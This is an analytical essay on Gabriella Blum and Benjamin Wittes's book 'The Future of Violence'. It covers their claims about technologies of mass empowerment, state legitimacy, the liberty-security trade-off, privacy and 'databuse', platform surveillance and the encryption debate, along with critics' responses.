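# Gabriella Blum on security, privacy and surveillance in "The Future of Violence"

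## The book and the threat it starts from

*The Future of Violence* is a 2015 book by Gabriella Blum, a professor of international law at Harvard, and Benjamin Wittes, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. It is about the state's duty to protect people once private individuals can do damage that used to take an army. When they announced the book on the national security website Lawfare, Wittes and Blum asked how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". They deny that more security generally means less liberty, defend some added surveillance, and give private companies a large part in defence. These positions all depend on the threat being real, which some critics think Wittes and Blum never established.

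Blum came to the subject from the law of war. According to her Harvard Law School faculty profile, she spent seven years as a legal adviser in the Israel Defense Forces and one year advising Israel's National Security Council before joining Harvard in 2005. Her interest in this problem began with the drones states used for targeted killings in the early 2000s. Unlike military aircraft, which few private people will ever own, drones are available to anyone, and she told Harvard Law School that she saw no realistic way to contain the technology.

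Wittes, who co-founded and edits Lawfare, came to the subject through cybersecurity and biosecurity. His *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010) already discussed "technologies of mass empowerment", the name he and Blum later used for technologies that give individuals powers only states once had. He had also taken from the political scientist James Fearon the picture of billions of people walking around with nuclear weapons in their pockets. At the book's launch event, the Brookings Institution's *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (2015), Wittes recalled reading up on cybersecurity and biosecurity at the same time and finding that the specialists in each field were having the same debate as though the other field did not exist. He expected the joint project to end in a list of policies, but he said Blum's questions about jurisdiction helped turn it into a work of political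 theory.

### Blum's spider

Blum's own contribution first appeared as *Invisible Threats* (Blum, 2012), an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. In it, she asks the reader to imagine finding a spider in the shower. It may be a real spider, either harmless or venomous. It may be a neighbour's cheap surveillance robot, sending pictures to a sports bar. Or it may be a robot that a business competitor has sent to kill. This robot checks the victim's DNA, injects an undetectable poison and destroys itself while the competitor is on holiday in Provence.

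In a shortened version for the Hoover Institution, Blum identifies three features of such weapons that make violence more likely: proliferation, remoteness and concealment. Proliferation matters because a government can watch, deter and bargain with other countries, but cannot easily do so with a very large number of individuals and small groups. Remoteness may lead an attacker who is physically safe and looking at targets on a screen to treat killing as a game. Concealment removes the fear of consequences, because courts and retaliatory strikes both depend on knowing who attacked. Blum calls a weapon with all three features a "perfect weapon", in a passage that Wittes (2012) reproduced on Lawfare in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*.

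These are reasons to expect more violence, not measurements of it, and Blum raised the obvious objections herself. People have predicted Armageddon after most innovations in weaponry, and it hasn't happened. States even signed a treaty against balloon warfare in 1899. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that society is now the least violent in recorded history, partly because trade and technology have made people more averse to violence. Killers also don't need advanced weapons. In Rwanda, Hutus murdered 800,000 people in a hundred days with little more than machetes.

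She replies that attack usually outruns defence "at least for a time", and that lethal devices will probably spread before any pacifying social force can catch up. She also doubts that mutual deterrence, which some people credit with keeping the nuclear peace, would work among owners of personal weapons. She seems right if concealment works as she describes, since nobody can threaten to strike back at an attacker they cannot find.

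### Many-to-many threats

The book extends the argument about robots to networked computers and biotechnology. All three technologies differ from nuclear weapons in ways they share, a contrast that Wittes drew in 2010. Governments built the bomb in secret and kept control of both the materials and the knowledge, whereas biotechnology developed in public, for medicine and farming, with materials that are neither scarce nor expensive. Research that helps to cure a disease can also help someone to cause one, so a state cannot forbid the harmful use without stifling the useful one. Prices also keep falling. Wittes cites the bioterrorism expert Christopher Chyba, who compared the spread of gene synthesis to computing's move from industrial machines to laptops and toys.

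As the security specialist Richard Austin (2015) put it in a review of *The Future of Violence*, mass vulnerability matches mass empowerment, because people who depend on computers for communications, commerce and the operation of aircraft have given attackers more targets.

Blum and Wittes call the result a world of many-to-many threats and defenses. At the Brookings Institution launch, Wittes argued that the power to attack becomes universal and distance stops limiting it, so any one state's power to keep its people safe is somewhat impaired. He said the world was heading there fast, not that it had arrived. Defence also spreads to companies and private people. The general idea had precedents, and Uthoff (2015), in a review of *The Future of Violence*, set the book beside earlier work by Philip Bobbitt, John Robb and Joseph Nye on the spread of power away from states.

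Blum told the launch audience that a state used to face about 192 other states, and now also faces hundreds of thousands of companies and organisations and seven billion people. She called this rough count a very extreme view. Seven billion is the number of people who might one day have the means to attack, and much of the dispute over the book is about the difference between that number and the number who would want to.

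Wittes and Blum open the book with three real events and change one fact in each. In the first, somebody blows up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig on purpose. Wittes said that much of the federal government worked on that assumption for a while in 2010, and that such an attack would have been the most significant on the United States since September 11, 2001. (It was the oil company BP, and not the Navy or the Coast Guard, that fought the spill.)

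The second case is a variation on the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and injured 17. The real sender labelled the letters and told recipients to take penicillin, whereas the attacker in this version wants to kill as many people as possible.

The third concerns Luis Mijangos, a Californian hacker who took over women's and girls' computers and used intimate pictures of them to extort more. A federal judge called this "cyberterrorism" and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Orange County Man Who Admitted Hacking Into Personal Computers Sentenced* (2011). Wittes said at the book's launch that about half of the victims were minors, but FindLaw's figures of at least 44 minors and 186 women put the share closer to a fifth. Blum and Wittes then imagine Mijangos in Nigeria. They write that many countries have "neither the will nor the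 means" to monitor such crime or extradite the suspects, in a passage quoted in Phil Torres's Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019).

Blum described a similar, real case in which a hacker who called himself OxOmar posted the details of tens of thousands of Israeli credit card holders. People generally believed he was a 19-year-old Saudi working from a café in Mexico, though nobody is certain. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Mexico could each claim jurisdiction, and Blum said international law does not settle which of them should act.

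The three altered cases do not support the premise equally. An oil rig is not one of the three technologies, and changing the cause of the explosion to sabotage shows how exposed a coastline is without showing that a lone amateur could have done it. The prime suspect in the anthrax case, Bruce Ivins, worked in biodefence, so if the investigators were right, the attack came from a trained insider. The case does show how hard it can be to find a culprit, since the investigation took seven years and doubts remain. The Mijangos case fits best, because one man with ordinary equipment had more than two hundred victims. By 2021 Kathryn Urban, in American University's *Book Review*, found the book's sextortion cases "almost pedestrian". Her remark supports the book's argument, but the harm whose spread it confirms is far smaller than anything an army does.

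### Why the state's legitimacy comes into it

The larger claim in Wittes and Blum's *The Future of Violence* (2015) is about the state, and it comes from Thomas Hobbes. In Hobbes's version of the social contract, people with no common power over them are never safe from one another, so they give up the use of force to a state strong enough to keep the peace, which he called the Leviathan. The liberty they have left is worth something because the Leviathan guards it. Wittes and Blum add Max Weber's definition of the modern state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory. If the state can no longer protect people who gave up force in exchange for protection, it has failed to keep its side of the bargain. According to the book's abstract, such governments "will lose their legitimacy".

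William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings who responded to the authors at the launch, accepted their argument from Hobbes, saying that without security everything else is in question. But he thought they relied too heavily on Weber. He argued that no state has ever had the full monopoly Weber described, because no state can guarantee every citizen's safety, and that people therefore keep a right to defend themselves.

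If perfect protection was never part of the bargain, a state does not break the bargain each time it fails somebody. By Blum's own figures, the United States has between 13,000 and 17,000 homicides a year, yet few Americans conclude that their government has forfeited its authority. The argument from legitimacy therefore needs a threshold of danger at which people stop believing that the state can defend them. Wittes came close to this when he spoke of an erosion of confidence in the state's capacity, but neither he nor Blum told the audience where the threshold lies.

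### Does the power to harm lead to harm?

In a *Cato Journal* review of *The Future of Violence*, Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, rejected the book's premise (Harper, 2015). He granted that almost every technology helps wrongdoers and that some people will put any new capability to evil use. But he argued that the harm won't necessarily outgrow the good, and that a greater capacity for evil doesn't translate directly into more evil acts. "Most people are nice," he wrote, and laws and incentives restrain those who are not. A reviewer at Reason was harsher and called the book "fear-mongering", citing chiefly its thought experiment about nuclear weapons in billions of pockets. That thought experiment does assume the point in dispute, that nearly everyone will get the means to do such harm.

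Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, challenged the authors, though he did not find their scenarios far-fetched. He said the capacity for violence is already enormous and asked why so little of this kind occurs. Educated cultists with sarin gas killed a dozen people in the Tokyo subway, while attackers with knives killed three times as many at a Chinese railway station.

The question had puzzled Wittes for years, and at the launch he offered two answers. One is that very few people want to end the world, and fewer still have the training. The other is that terrorists are unimaginative and repeat what worked last time. Suicide bombing went from almost unheard of to the preferred method within a few years, after Hezbollah and then Hamas showed that it worked. Since September 11, Al-Qaeda has kept returning to aeroplanes.

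The first answer supports much of Harper's position, since a tiny group of capable fanatics is far smaller than seven billion threats. The second is less comforting than it sounds, because if attackers copy others, a quiet period lasts only until somebody demonstrates a new method. Wizner remarked that in that case Blum and Wittes had done a disservice by publishing. Wittes said they had worried about that.

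Blum answered that technology adds new attackers to the old ones. It takes a certain kind of person to assault somebody face to face. Mijangos, she suggested, might never have stood outside a window with a camera, but a computer let him do something similar from a distance. This is the remoteness argument from her essay, and it is plausible for extortion and harassment. It is much less clear that it applies to mass killing, because even someone who is not held back by squeamishness at a distance still needs a motive.

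In 2010 Wittes wrote that if the world reached 2025 without a major man-made biological event, the reason would be attackers' lack of imagination and technical skill, not a lack of opportunity. The year passed without a known mass-casualty biological attack. This supports Harper and Wizner, but only weakly, because an attack with a one-in-twenty chance each year would still fail to happen in fifteen years nearly half the time. Wittes's explanation also depends on skill staying scarce, and evidence from AI systems now bears on that assumption.

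### Whether states catch up

Harper also objected that defences follow closely behind dangers. Galston argued similarly that insurgents may move first, but functioning states usually catch up and the old balance of power returns. His examples were Egypt, where the old order was back four years after the Tahrir Square protests, and China, whose government had learned to control the internet.

Both are cases of rulers regaining control over dissent, which takes different skills from protecting people against attack. A government can be very good at censorship and still fail to stop an epidemic. But before Galston spoke, Blum had already conceded the broader point that technology empowers states too. They may turn out to gain the most from it, she said, though who gains more overall is an open question. Lieutenant Colonel Cameron Pringle of the US Air Force, reviewing *The Future of Violence*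 in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, also saw room for "super-empowered states", though he thought the balance was shifting towards individuals.

Galston also found a "split personality" in the book. Near the start the authors say that new technologies weaken states relative to their citizens, and about 250 pages later they call the Leviathan "the best friend we've got". Both can be true, since a weakened state may still protect people better than the alternatives. Torres started from the same premise and could not see why the state system would survive.

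The remaining question is how much damage an attacker can do before the defenders catch up. The damage from stolen credit cards is tolerable, but the damage from a contagious engineered virus may not be. Harper named virology as the possible exception, though he added that controls on tools and surveillance of people in the field were already in place or on the way. At the launch, Wittes based his case on this danger, saying that engineered germs might be "species-ending". When Galston answered that nuclear weapons were too, Blum pointed out that only a handful of states had them.

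Wizner feared the reaction to a terrorist attack more than the attack itself. Between 30,000 and 50,000 people die on American roads each year, and the country could bring that close to 2,000 with automatic speeding tickets and a breathalyser in every ignition. It chooses not to because the loss of freedom would be too great, and he thought that choice was probably right. Yet after an attack that kills three people in Boston or twelve in Paris, politicians ask what must change so that it never happens again. He had in mind the "One Percent Doctrine", the view that a severe enough threat requires action however unlikely it is, and he gave the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of action that was worse than doing nothing.

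The comparison is strong for bombings and shootings but weaker for pandemics, because road deaths stay within a known range from year to year and a pandemic's toll does not. Wizner seems to have seen this, since he complained that Blum and Wittes had discussed cyberattacks, drones and human extinction together, which he expected to produce the worst politics. Harper wanted separate books on specific technologies for a related reason. Blum agreed that the threats were very different. She said she and Wittes had tried to keep the extreme case from dominating the discussion, so that people would talk about the more mundane and likelier harms. She had earlier told Harvard Law School that people would have to address some of the threat from technology and accept the remainder "as a fact of life". Wizner was asking politicians to say something similar.

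## Why the authors reject a trade-off between liberty and security

Politicians and judges often assume that more security generally means less liberty, and the reverse. People on both sides of the debate about terrorism accept this view, known as the balance thesis. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that in wartime the balance shifts towards order. Senator Russ Feingold, who cast the Senate's only vote against the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after September 11, complained that the Bush administration had failed to get the balance right.

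Blum and Wittes think it is wrong to picture liberty and security as a trade-off. Wittes had already argued this in *Against a Crude Balance* (2011), a paper for Brookings. Blum started from a milder position. In *Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists* (2010), she and Philip Heymann, a colleague at Harvard, wrote that the supposed tension between security and democratic values was usually "contrived or misconceived". But they still recommended "balance", by which they meant reconciling security with civil liberties, the human rights of others, limits on presidential power and America's standing among democracies. Wittes cited them as people who reject a stark choice between liberty and security but then return to the idea of balancing them.

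### The frontier

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give the most careful version of the balance thesis in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). On a graph with liberty on one axis and security on the other, a government that has overlooked some useful measures sits inside a line they call the frontier. It can still increase one good without reducing the other, or increase both. Once it has taken every such measure, it reaches the frontier, where any further gain in security reduces liberty.

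They also argue that only "a very dysfunctional government" would turn down a measure that increases both liberty and security, since it would please people who want more of either. Advanced democracies should therefore rarely miss such measures, and so should usually be close to the frontier. This argument assumes only that governments have already taken the easy opportunities to increase both, not that liberty and security inherently conflict.

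Wittes replies that the existence of a frontier shows almost nothing by itself, because any two goods conflict at some point. One could draw the same graph for liberty and public health, since compulsory vaccination restricts people, yet nobody describes a general tension between health and freedom. The frontier matters only if governments are close to it. He recognises that Posner and Vermeule believe they are, but says this makes their view hard to distinguish from the ordinary balance thesis.

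That is a fair description, but it isn't a refutation, because Wittes never shows directly that democracies are far from the frontier. The critics he quotes have better evidence that governments fall short of it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier lists reinforced cockpit doors among the few things that may have made flying safer after September 11. Stronger doors don't reduce passengers' privacy, yet the American government required them only after the attacks. The legal scholar Laura Donohue describes policies that damaged both liberty and security, such as coercive questioning in Northern Ireland, which increased support for the republican paramilitaries.

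The political argument also has a gap. A measure can help both liberty and security and still lack a sponsor, because somebody has to pay for it. And Posner and Vermeule accept that the frontier moves. If technology is changing as fast as Blum and Wittes believe, governments will often lag behind it and leave useful measures untried.

Posner and Vermeule may still be right about the measures people fight over. Nobody challenges reinforced cockpit doors in the Supreme Court, but people do sue over wiretaps, partly because wiretaps have victims. So the trade-off thesis fails as a general rule but still describes many of the hardest cases.

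### Somalia and North Korea

At the Brookings Institution launch, Wittes said that if the balance thesis were true, Somalia should be the freest country in the world, because it was the least governed and least secure, and North Korea should be the safest. The 2011 paper makes the same point using ratings from Freedom House, which grades countries on political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House rated New Zealand, Uruguay and the Scandinavian states among the freest countries, and Somalia and North Korea among the least free. Wittes didn't compare death rates, and thought it enough to ask readers which group of countries they would feel safer in.

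He explains the pattern by combining Hobbes's political theory with that of Montesquieu and Locke. Hobbes argued that liberty is worth little without a state to keep the peace. Montesquieu defined political liberty as the "tranquillity of spirit" that people have when they believe themselves secure, and he thought it impossible where one body both makes the laws and carries them out. Locke observed that a subject injured by such a ruler has no judge to appeal to. A North Korean may run little risk of being mugged, but he is neither free nor safe because the state can send him to a labour camp.

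Wittes also tries to show that the other side misuses Benjamin Franklin's line about people who give up "essential Liberty" for "a little temporary Safety". The line comes from a 1755 letter. The Pennsylvania Assembly wanted to tax the Penn family's lands to pay for defence of the frontier, and the governor, whom the family had appointed, kept vetoing the tax. The liberty Franklin had in mind was the Assembly's right to govern and defend the colony. Austin's review confirms that the book repeats this history. The history corrects a popular misquotation, but Franklin's meaning cannot settle whether the balance thesis is true.

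The comparison between countries refutes the crude thesis that more liberty generally means less security, since the freest countries are not among the most dangerous. But it is weak evidence about whether one more security measure in one country would reduce liberty. Rich households both spend more and save more than poor ones, yet no household can spend and save the same dollar. Similarly, wealth, peace and honest courts may make a country both freer and safer, but its next wiretap may still reduce liberty. Posner and Vermeule could accept everything Wittes says about Somalia and reply that it is far inside the frontier at which more security requires less liberty.

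Judging a single measure requires comparing the same country with and without it. Wittes takes an example from the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt. The British had fewer rights in 1940 than in 1936 because their government had gone to war, but Bobbitt says the proper comparison is with the rights they would have had in 1940 if Britain had given Hitler a free hand in Europe. This is the right test, but it is easy to abuse. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the war, and an official who imagines a terrible enough alternative can justify almost anything. Wizner had this worry about the One Percent Doctrine.

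### Hostile symbiosis

Wittes replaces the scale with a "hostile symbiosis", a relation in which two things depend on each other and can also harm each other. He got the phrase from a friend, and his research assistant traced it to *The Science of Life*, a 1929 survey of biology by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and Wells's son G. P. Wells. They applied it to the tissues of the body, which share a parentage and do best when they work together, though each will benefit at the others' expense if it can. Only regulation and "elaborate adjustment" keep the arrangement good for all.

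According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the book borrows both the phrase and the passage, and adds privacy as a third element. The reviewer welcomed the framework but noted that Wittes and Blum give no concrete instructions for making the adjustments.

If liberty and security sit on a scale, one can gain only what the other loses. In a symbiosis, a change may help both, harm both, or help one at the other's expense. In Wittes's examples, catching serial killers makes people freer, spying on political dissidents makes them less free, and better protection of online data against identity thieves increases both privacy and security. Symbiosis is a more accurate model than the scale, but because it allows every outcome, it cannot predict which one will occur. Its usefulness depends on the three questions Wittes attaches to it: whose liberty and security a measure affects, which kinds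 of each, and whether one is looking at individuals or at society as a whole.

### A wiretap that catches innocent people

Wittes mentions a surveillance programme that gives intelligence officers valuable leads on terrorists but also involves some snooping on innocent people. Suppose it taps the phones of a thousand people, ten of whom are planning to bomb a train.

Wittes would first ask whose liberty and security are at stake. He argues that one person's liberty and security nearly always rise and fall together, because someone who is physically safer is also freer to do as she likes. Conflicts usually arise between different people. When an agency monitors 1,000 people to find ten plotters, passengers become safer and freer to travel. The plotters lose both liberty and security, and nobody objects to that, but the other 990 people lose some privacy and risk mistaken arrest. The agency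 could leave them alone if it knew who the plotters were, so Wittes attributes the difficulty to poor information rather than to a conflict between liberty and security.

This improves on the image of a scale, because talk of what "we" give up for "our" safety hides how much more some people give up than others. A retired professor in the launch audience was worried about this. She thought governments increasingly sided with companies over ordinary citizens, and asked whose security the authors wanted to protect. Wittes agreed that people often neglect the question. He pointed out that Americans have a constitutional right to own a gun but need a licence to drive a car. He said the framers of the Constitution were thinking about a free state's ability to defend itself, while the rules for drivers reflect a concern for other people's safety.

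But the division into winners and losers becomes less clear as a programme grows. The 990 also ride trains, so each of them gains a little protection and loses a little privacy. If the programme covers the whole population, the same people gain and lose, and each faces something very like the old trade-off. Wittes allows for such exceptions but calls them rare. They matter a great deal here because, according to Pringle's review, the book defends letting law enforcement gather metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Such metadata became controversial after the public learned of the National Security Agency's (NSA) collection programmes.

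Asking which kinds of liberty and security are involved reveals other harms that a single total for "security" would conceal. The programme protects people against bombs, but makes them less secure against an official who misuses the recordings. It also makes them freer to travel but less free to speak frankly to a lawyer or a journalist.

Finally, the answer may depend on whether one is thinking about individuals or society. One can ask whether the intrusion on the 990 is worth the protection for the passengers, or whether people are freer and safer in a country whose government has this power. Wittes admits that these questions can have different answers. Executing a known serial rapist without trial might increase a society's total liberty, he says, but a society that respects individual rights would not do it. He accepts that in such cases it is proper to talk of balancing society's liberty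 against one person's rights.

Wittes still has to weigh one thing against another, but he weighs the claims of particular people instead of liberty and security in general. This makes it harder to ignore whoever loses out, though it does not make the choice easier.

At the launch, Wizner agreed that the usual talk of security against privacy was wrong, but said that some conflicts are real and that people cannot always define social goods in ways that make them compatible. He quoted the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's remark that freedom for the wolves has often meant death for the sheep. Wittes can accept Berlin's remark, since wolves and sheep are different parties with opposed interests. Wizner's warning about definitions is harder to answer, because if only secure liberty counts as liberty, almost any effective security measure will appear to increase it, and a real loss of liberty will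 not be counted.

### What privacy is for

Whether a phone record in a government database makes anyone less free depends partly on what privacy protects. In a passage that Harvard Law School quotes, "The Future of Violence" says that the concept of privacy "badly describes the value we wish to protect" when people routinely exchange data about themselves for services. Its example is the credit card company that monitors purchases for signs of fraud, which customers know about and are grateful for.

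Wittes had used the same example in his paper *Databuse* (2011). There he argues that lawyers developed privacy as a separate idea only when property rights no longer gave people enough protection. Trespass law protected people as long as spying on them meant entering their houses. The instant camera and the wiretap removed the need to enter, and the law had to adapt. Wittes thinks that large collections of personal data now require another new idea, and he suggests a right against "databuse", the malicious, careless or unjustified handling of people's data against their interests and without their knowing consent. On this view, people are injured when somebody uses their data to hurt them, not when somebody merely holds it.

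The credit card case shows that people don't object to all monitoring, but it shows much less about monitoring by the state. The customer chose the bank and can leave it, the bank watches to protect her, and a mistake usually ends with a phone call. She can't opt out of monitoring by an intelligence agency, whose mistakes can end in an arrest. Harvard Law School also describes these customers as ceding privacy to feel more secure, which is a trade, even if it is a good one that people make gladly.

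Wittes is least convincing about harm that involves no misuse. He uses the term "privacy as sentiment" for people's discomfort at strangers having information about them, and he thinks such feelings lose in politics because they are vague. In the long dispute over giving American officials the records of European airline passengers, he found that critics rarely named a specific harm. But he also classes as sentiment the argument by the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Jeffrey Rosen that people who know they are under surveillance behave differently and conform more. This effect is more than a feeling, because if one of the 990 stops calling a journalist, she has lost some liberty even if nobody ever listens to the tape.

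In *The Privacy Paradox*, Wittes and Jodie Liu (2015) ask whom people want privacy from, a question that ordinary talk about privacy leaves out. A pregnant teenager who searches online for an abortion provider gives information to Google but keeps it from her parents. Wittes and Liu argue that public debate counts the loss of privacy and dismisses the gain as mere convenience. They typed the beginnings of sentences into Google and recorded the endings it suggested, which partly reflect what other people search for. For "I think I am", the suggestions included "pregnant", "depressed" and "gay". "Symptoms of HIV" appeared alongside symptoms of high blood pressure, though about 0.3 per cent of Americans had HIV and 31 per cent of adults had high blood pressure.

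These results show that people ask a search engine things they might not ask a doctor or a parent, but many may not think about the record at all, so the results don't show that people deliberately chose to let Google know instead of their parents. Ryan Calo, in *Siri Is Judging You*, agreed that the debate does a poor job of counting privacy gains and losses, and gave the example of the shared telephone line of the 1940s, on which any neighbour could listen. Wittes and Liu also avoid saying that technology has increased privacy overall, and they acknowledge that some people mainly fear the government.

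The teenager's case became harder after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and several states banned it. A search record that once seemed a remote worry could now be used as evidence, so people who decide whom to fear are also guessing about future laws.

### Little Brothers and the state

Blum put the same idea more personally at the launch. She said she would not mind the NSA reading all her emails, but she worried about her colleagues reading them, and about teenagers who she felt sure could break into her account. She and Wittes call such people Little Brothers, meaning private people and groups able to spy on or harm others, as opposed to the Big Brother state. Some are large, since Blum included corporations and cults. The book also refers to "Medium-Sized Brothers", a phrase Urban quotes.

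Little Brothers can threaten speech as well as privacy. Wittes said that when unknown attackers tried to force Lawfare offline, he felt more violated than he would have if he had been robbed at gunpoint. People used to worry about government censorship, but now private attackers could also silence a website or make its owners pay for protection. Galston, who had been robbed at gunpoint, disagreed. Lying on the grass and expecting to die had convinced him that Hobbes was right that life comes first.

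If the intruder is a private person, state monitoring can protect privacy. If investigators watching for malicious software had stopped Luis Mijangos early, they would have seen some private data but prevented him from obtaining far more intimate material from many women and girls. This is the best case for the authors' view, and it depends on how common and dangerous such intruders are. Harper's objection that the threat is unproven applies to the claim that people should now worry less about the state and more about one another, but not to the argument from Hobbes and Montesquieu, which would hold even in a world without hackers.

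Blum called her ranking of these fears "a matter of personal sensibility", which limits how far it applies to others. As a former government adviser, she has less reason than many people to expect a government to use her emails against her. Martin Luther King had more reason to expect such treatment. The FBI bugged his hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Like Mijangos, the FBI used intimate material to control someone. People who are comfortable with state monitoring cannot consent to it on behalf of people like King.

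Blum's position does include a safeguard, which is democratic accountability. She told Harvard Law School that she was comfortable with surveillance "within bounds" if it protected her from Little Brothers, who have "far less accountability than democratic government has". At the launch she said that Locke had been more right than Hobbes, because the state can be a threat too. But the FBI of the 1960s belonged to a democratic government, and its campaign against King was secret, so voters could not punish it. An elected government is accountable for surveillance only if somebody outside the agency can find out what it does and stop it. In *Deference, Power, and Emerging Security Threats*, McNeal reviewed the book alongside a history of American judges deferring to the government on national security. He concluded that a more protective security state would need significant involvement from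 Congress if people were to keep their rights.

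## Surveillance of platforms and the duties of companies

Blum and Wittes defend platform surveillance more fully than any other kind of monitoring. It means watching over the use of a public place or service to keep it safe, without choosing a person to investigate. Their chapter on it in *The Future of Violence* builds on an idea that Wittes developed alone in his 2011 paper. To Wittes, a platform is any base for activity that is open to the public, such as a playground, the air travel network, the post or the internet. It may belong to a government or a company. A company's internal computer network doesn't count, because the public can't use it.

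Wittes starts from the observation that people abandon places they do not trust. Children stay away from a playground where drug dealers work, and Americans used the post much less during the anthrax attacks of 2001. A police officer who patrols the playground restricts the children very little and lets them use it again. The dealers lose some freedom, but a neighbourhood that asks for the patrol has already decided that the children's freedom matters more. The patrol illustrates the beneficial side of what Wittes calls hostile symbiosis.

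### Roads and airports

The book's historical example is the Roman road network, which ran for about 80,000 kilometres and carried troops, trade and bandits. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's retelling, robbery grew so bad after Julius Caesar's murder that parts of the network became almost impassable. Rome responded with executions, searches and sentries along the roads, and restored order within a year.

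The example shows how insecurity can ruin a platform. It is less helpful for judging whether people are free once soldiers have secured it, since a traveller whom the sentries mistook for a bandit had little hope of a fair hearing. Wittes and Blum also discuss the American railroads, according to Professional Security's review of *The Future of Violence*. The Pinkerton detective agency, a private company, did much of the policing there and also helped employers break strikes, which suggests that those who guard a platform may serve its owner more than its users.

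Blum and Wittes use airport screening as their modern example. It is slow and invasive, and Wittes points out that screeners touch passengers in ways that might elsewhere lead to prosecution. But passengers travel safely in return, and American University's reviewer quotes Blum and Wittes calling well-designed measures of this sort "net plusses for liberty". Blum told Harvard Law School that screening is surveillance whether or not people call it that. Wittes had made the same point about "community-oriented policing", a phrase he thought people used to avoid admitting that they like some surveillance.

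The freedom that screening adds depends on how many people would stop flying without it. A passenger who would have boarded anyway gains some safety, but no new freedom to travel. People may also return to the airports because the searches look thorough, even if the searches catch nobody. An argument based on public confidence therefore needs separate evidence that the surveillance works.

### Four conditions

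American courts already allow some searches of this kind without a warrant. Under the "special needs" doctrine, the Supreme Court has upheld sobriety checkpoints on roads and drug tests for railway workers. Wittes finds the doctrine incomplete, because it assumes that every search costs some freedom and asks only whether the security is worth it. He wants to know when surveillance leaves people freer, and he gives four conditions:

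1. The surveillance covers the platform as a whole and targets no individual.
2. It aims to prevent harm, not to investigate a crime.
3. It treats all users alike.
4. The intrusion fits the threat, and the public believes that the platform needs it.

Wittes's test case was a proposal for government sensors that would scan internet traffic, including private email, for malicious code. Many people in business and civil liberties groups were horrified. He thought the sensors were much more like the Postal Service's scanning of mail for anthrax spores, which the public calls screening and accepts.

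Both systems search without starting from a suspect. The postal equipment checks the mail in general for spores and only then looks for the envelope that carries them, and the sensors would treat code the same way. The two differ after an alarm. A contaminated envelope probably came from the attacker, whereas malicious code often comes from the computer of somebody who is already a victim, so the scan may single out the people it is meant to protect.

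Both systems count as prevention if they only stop the dangerous item. Wittes accepts that an alarm may lead to an investigation, as when a patrol officer's dog smells explosives on somebody. A system is still preventing attacks if it deletes harmless messages at once, but it becomes an archive for investigators if it stores them for officials to search later. By this test, the metadata collection that Blum and Wittes also defend isn't platform surveillance, because investigators want those records to find particular people. Blum and Wittes therefore need a separate argument for it.

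Equal treatment is harder to apply to a network that crosses borders than to letters, where it is fairly simple. American law gives foreigners abroad less protection from American surveillance than it gives citizens, though they all use the same internet. Blum told the audience at the Brookings Institution that the United States could not go on treating the privacy of Germans or Argentinians as none of its concern. Wittes's wording also seems to allow extra attention to a group whose members are reasonably likely to pose a high risk, and an official could use that to justify searching Muslim passengers more often.

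Harper's doubts about the danger matter most to whether an intrusion fits the threat. If defences follow closely behind new dangers, as he argued in his review of *The Future of Violence*, the dangers justify less intrusion than Blum and Wittes suppose. The anthrax scan fits its threat well, since the attacks had been deadly and a test for spores reveals nothing about what a letter says. Malicious code is a much more common problem, but a machine has to search the contents of messages to find it. Wittes also makes public belief part of the condition, and the public can be wrong. He observes that people who think the threat to air travel is mostly hype resent the screening more. Soon after an attack, frightened people might think almost any measure necessary.

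Wittes adds two questions, about false positives and about abuse. If the sensors check a billion messages a day and wrongly flag one in a million, they will flag a thousand innocent messages daily. Few people will mind if the system only holds back an attachment, but a thousand errors a day is intolerable if an agent reads the message or visits the sender.

Sensors that search email for malicious code are easier to abuse than anthrax detectors. A spore detector can't be adjusted to read letters, but a software change that no user would notice could make the email sensors search for names or political slogans. The system might meet all four conditions at first and violate them a year later, so somebody outside the agency has to be able to check what the sensors are searching for.

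### When spying weakens the platform

At the launch, Wizner mainly objected that states often weaken systems in order to spy on them. In his view, the usual debate between security and privacy obscures a conflict between security and surveillance. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed American and British agencies exploiting flaws in communications systems and creating new ones. An agency that keeps a flaw open for its own use also leaves it open to criminals and foreign spies, whereas airport screening does not damage the aeroplane. Wizner cited Richard Clarke, a member of the president's panel on the NSA, who told Congress that protecting American systems from China mattered more than breaking into Chinese ones, because the Americans had more to lose.

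None of the four conditions directly covers a hidden weakness in everybody's software. Such a weakness targets no individual and treats all users alike, and Wittes measures the intrusion on people rather than the damage to the system. He could reply that a measure that makes a platform less safe is not platform security. That is a reasonable reading of his paper, but then the requirement that a measure not make the platform less safe should be a fifth condition, since officials who want access will not raise it themselves.

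The dispute over encryption raises the same problem. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, and the company that carries it has no key. The sensors in Wittes's example could not find malicious code in a message encrypted this way. In 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, warned that such encryption was preventing investigators from reading messages even with a warrant.

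Wittes, writing without Blum, treated the dispute as two questions in *Thoughts on Encryption and Going Dark, Part II* (2015). He agreed with Comey that a network no government can search is undesirable, calling it "the world's largest ungoverned space" and comparing it to a city where the police cannot patrol or carry out a search even with a court's permission. He was much less sure that companies could give investigators access without making everyone less safe.

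Benjamin Wittes, Blum's co-author, took seriously *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report in which computer security experts gave three reasons for thinking that companies could not guarantee governments access to encrypted messages and still keep those messages secure. Good systems now delete each key soon after using it, so that someone who steals one key cannot read old messages, and guaranteed access would reverse that practice. It would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Whoever stored the keys would also become a very attractive target for hackers.

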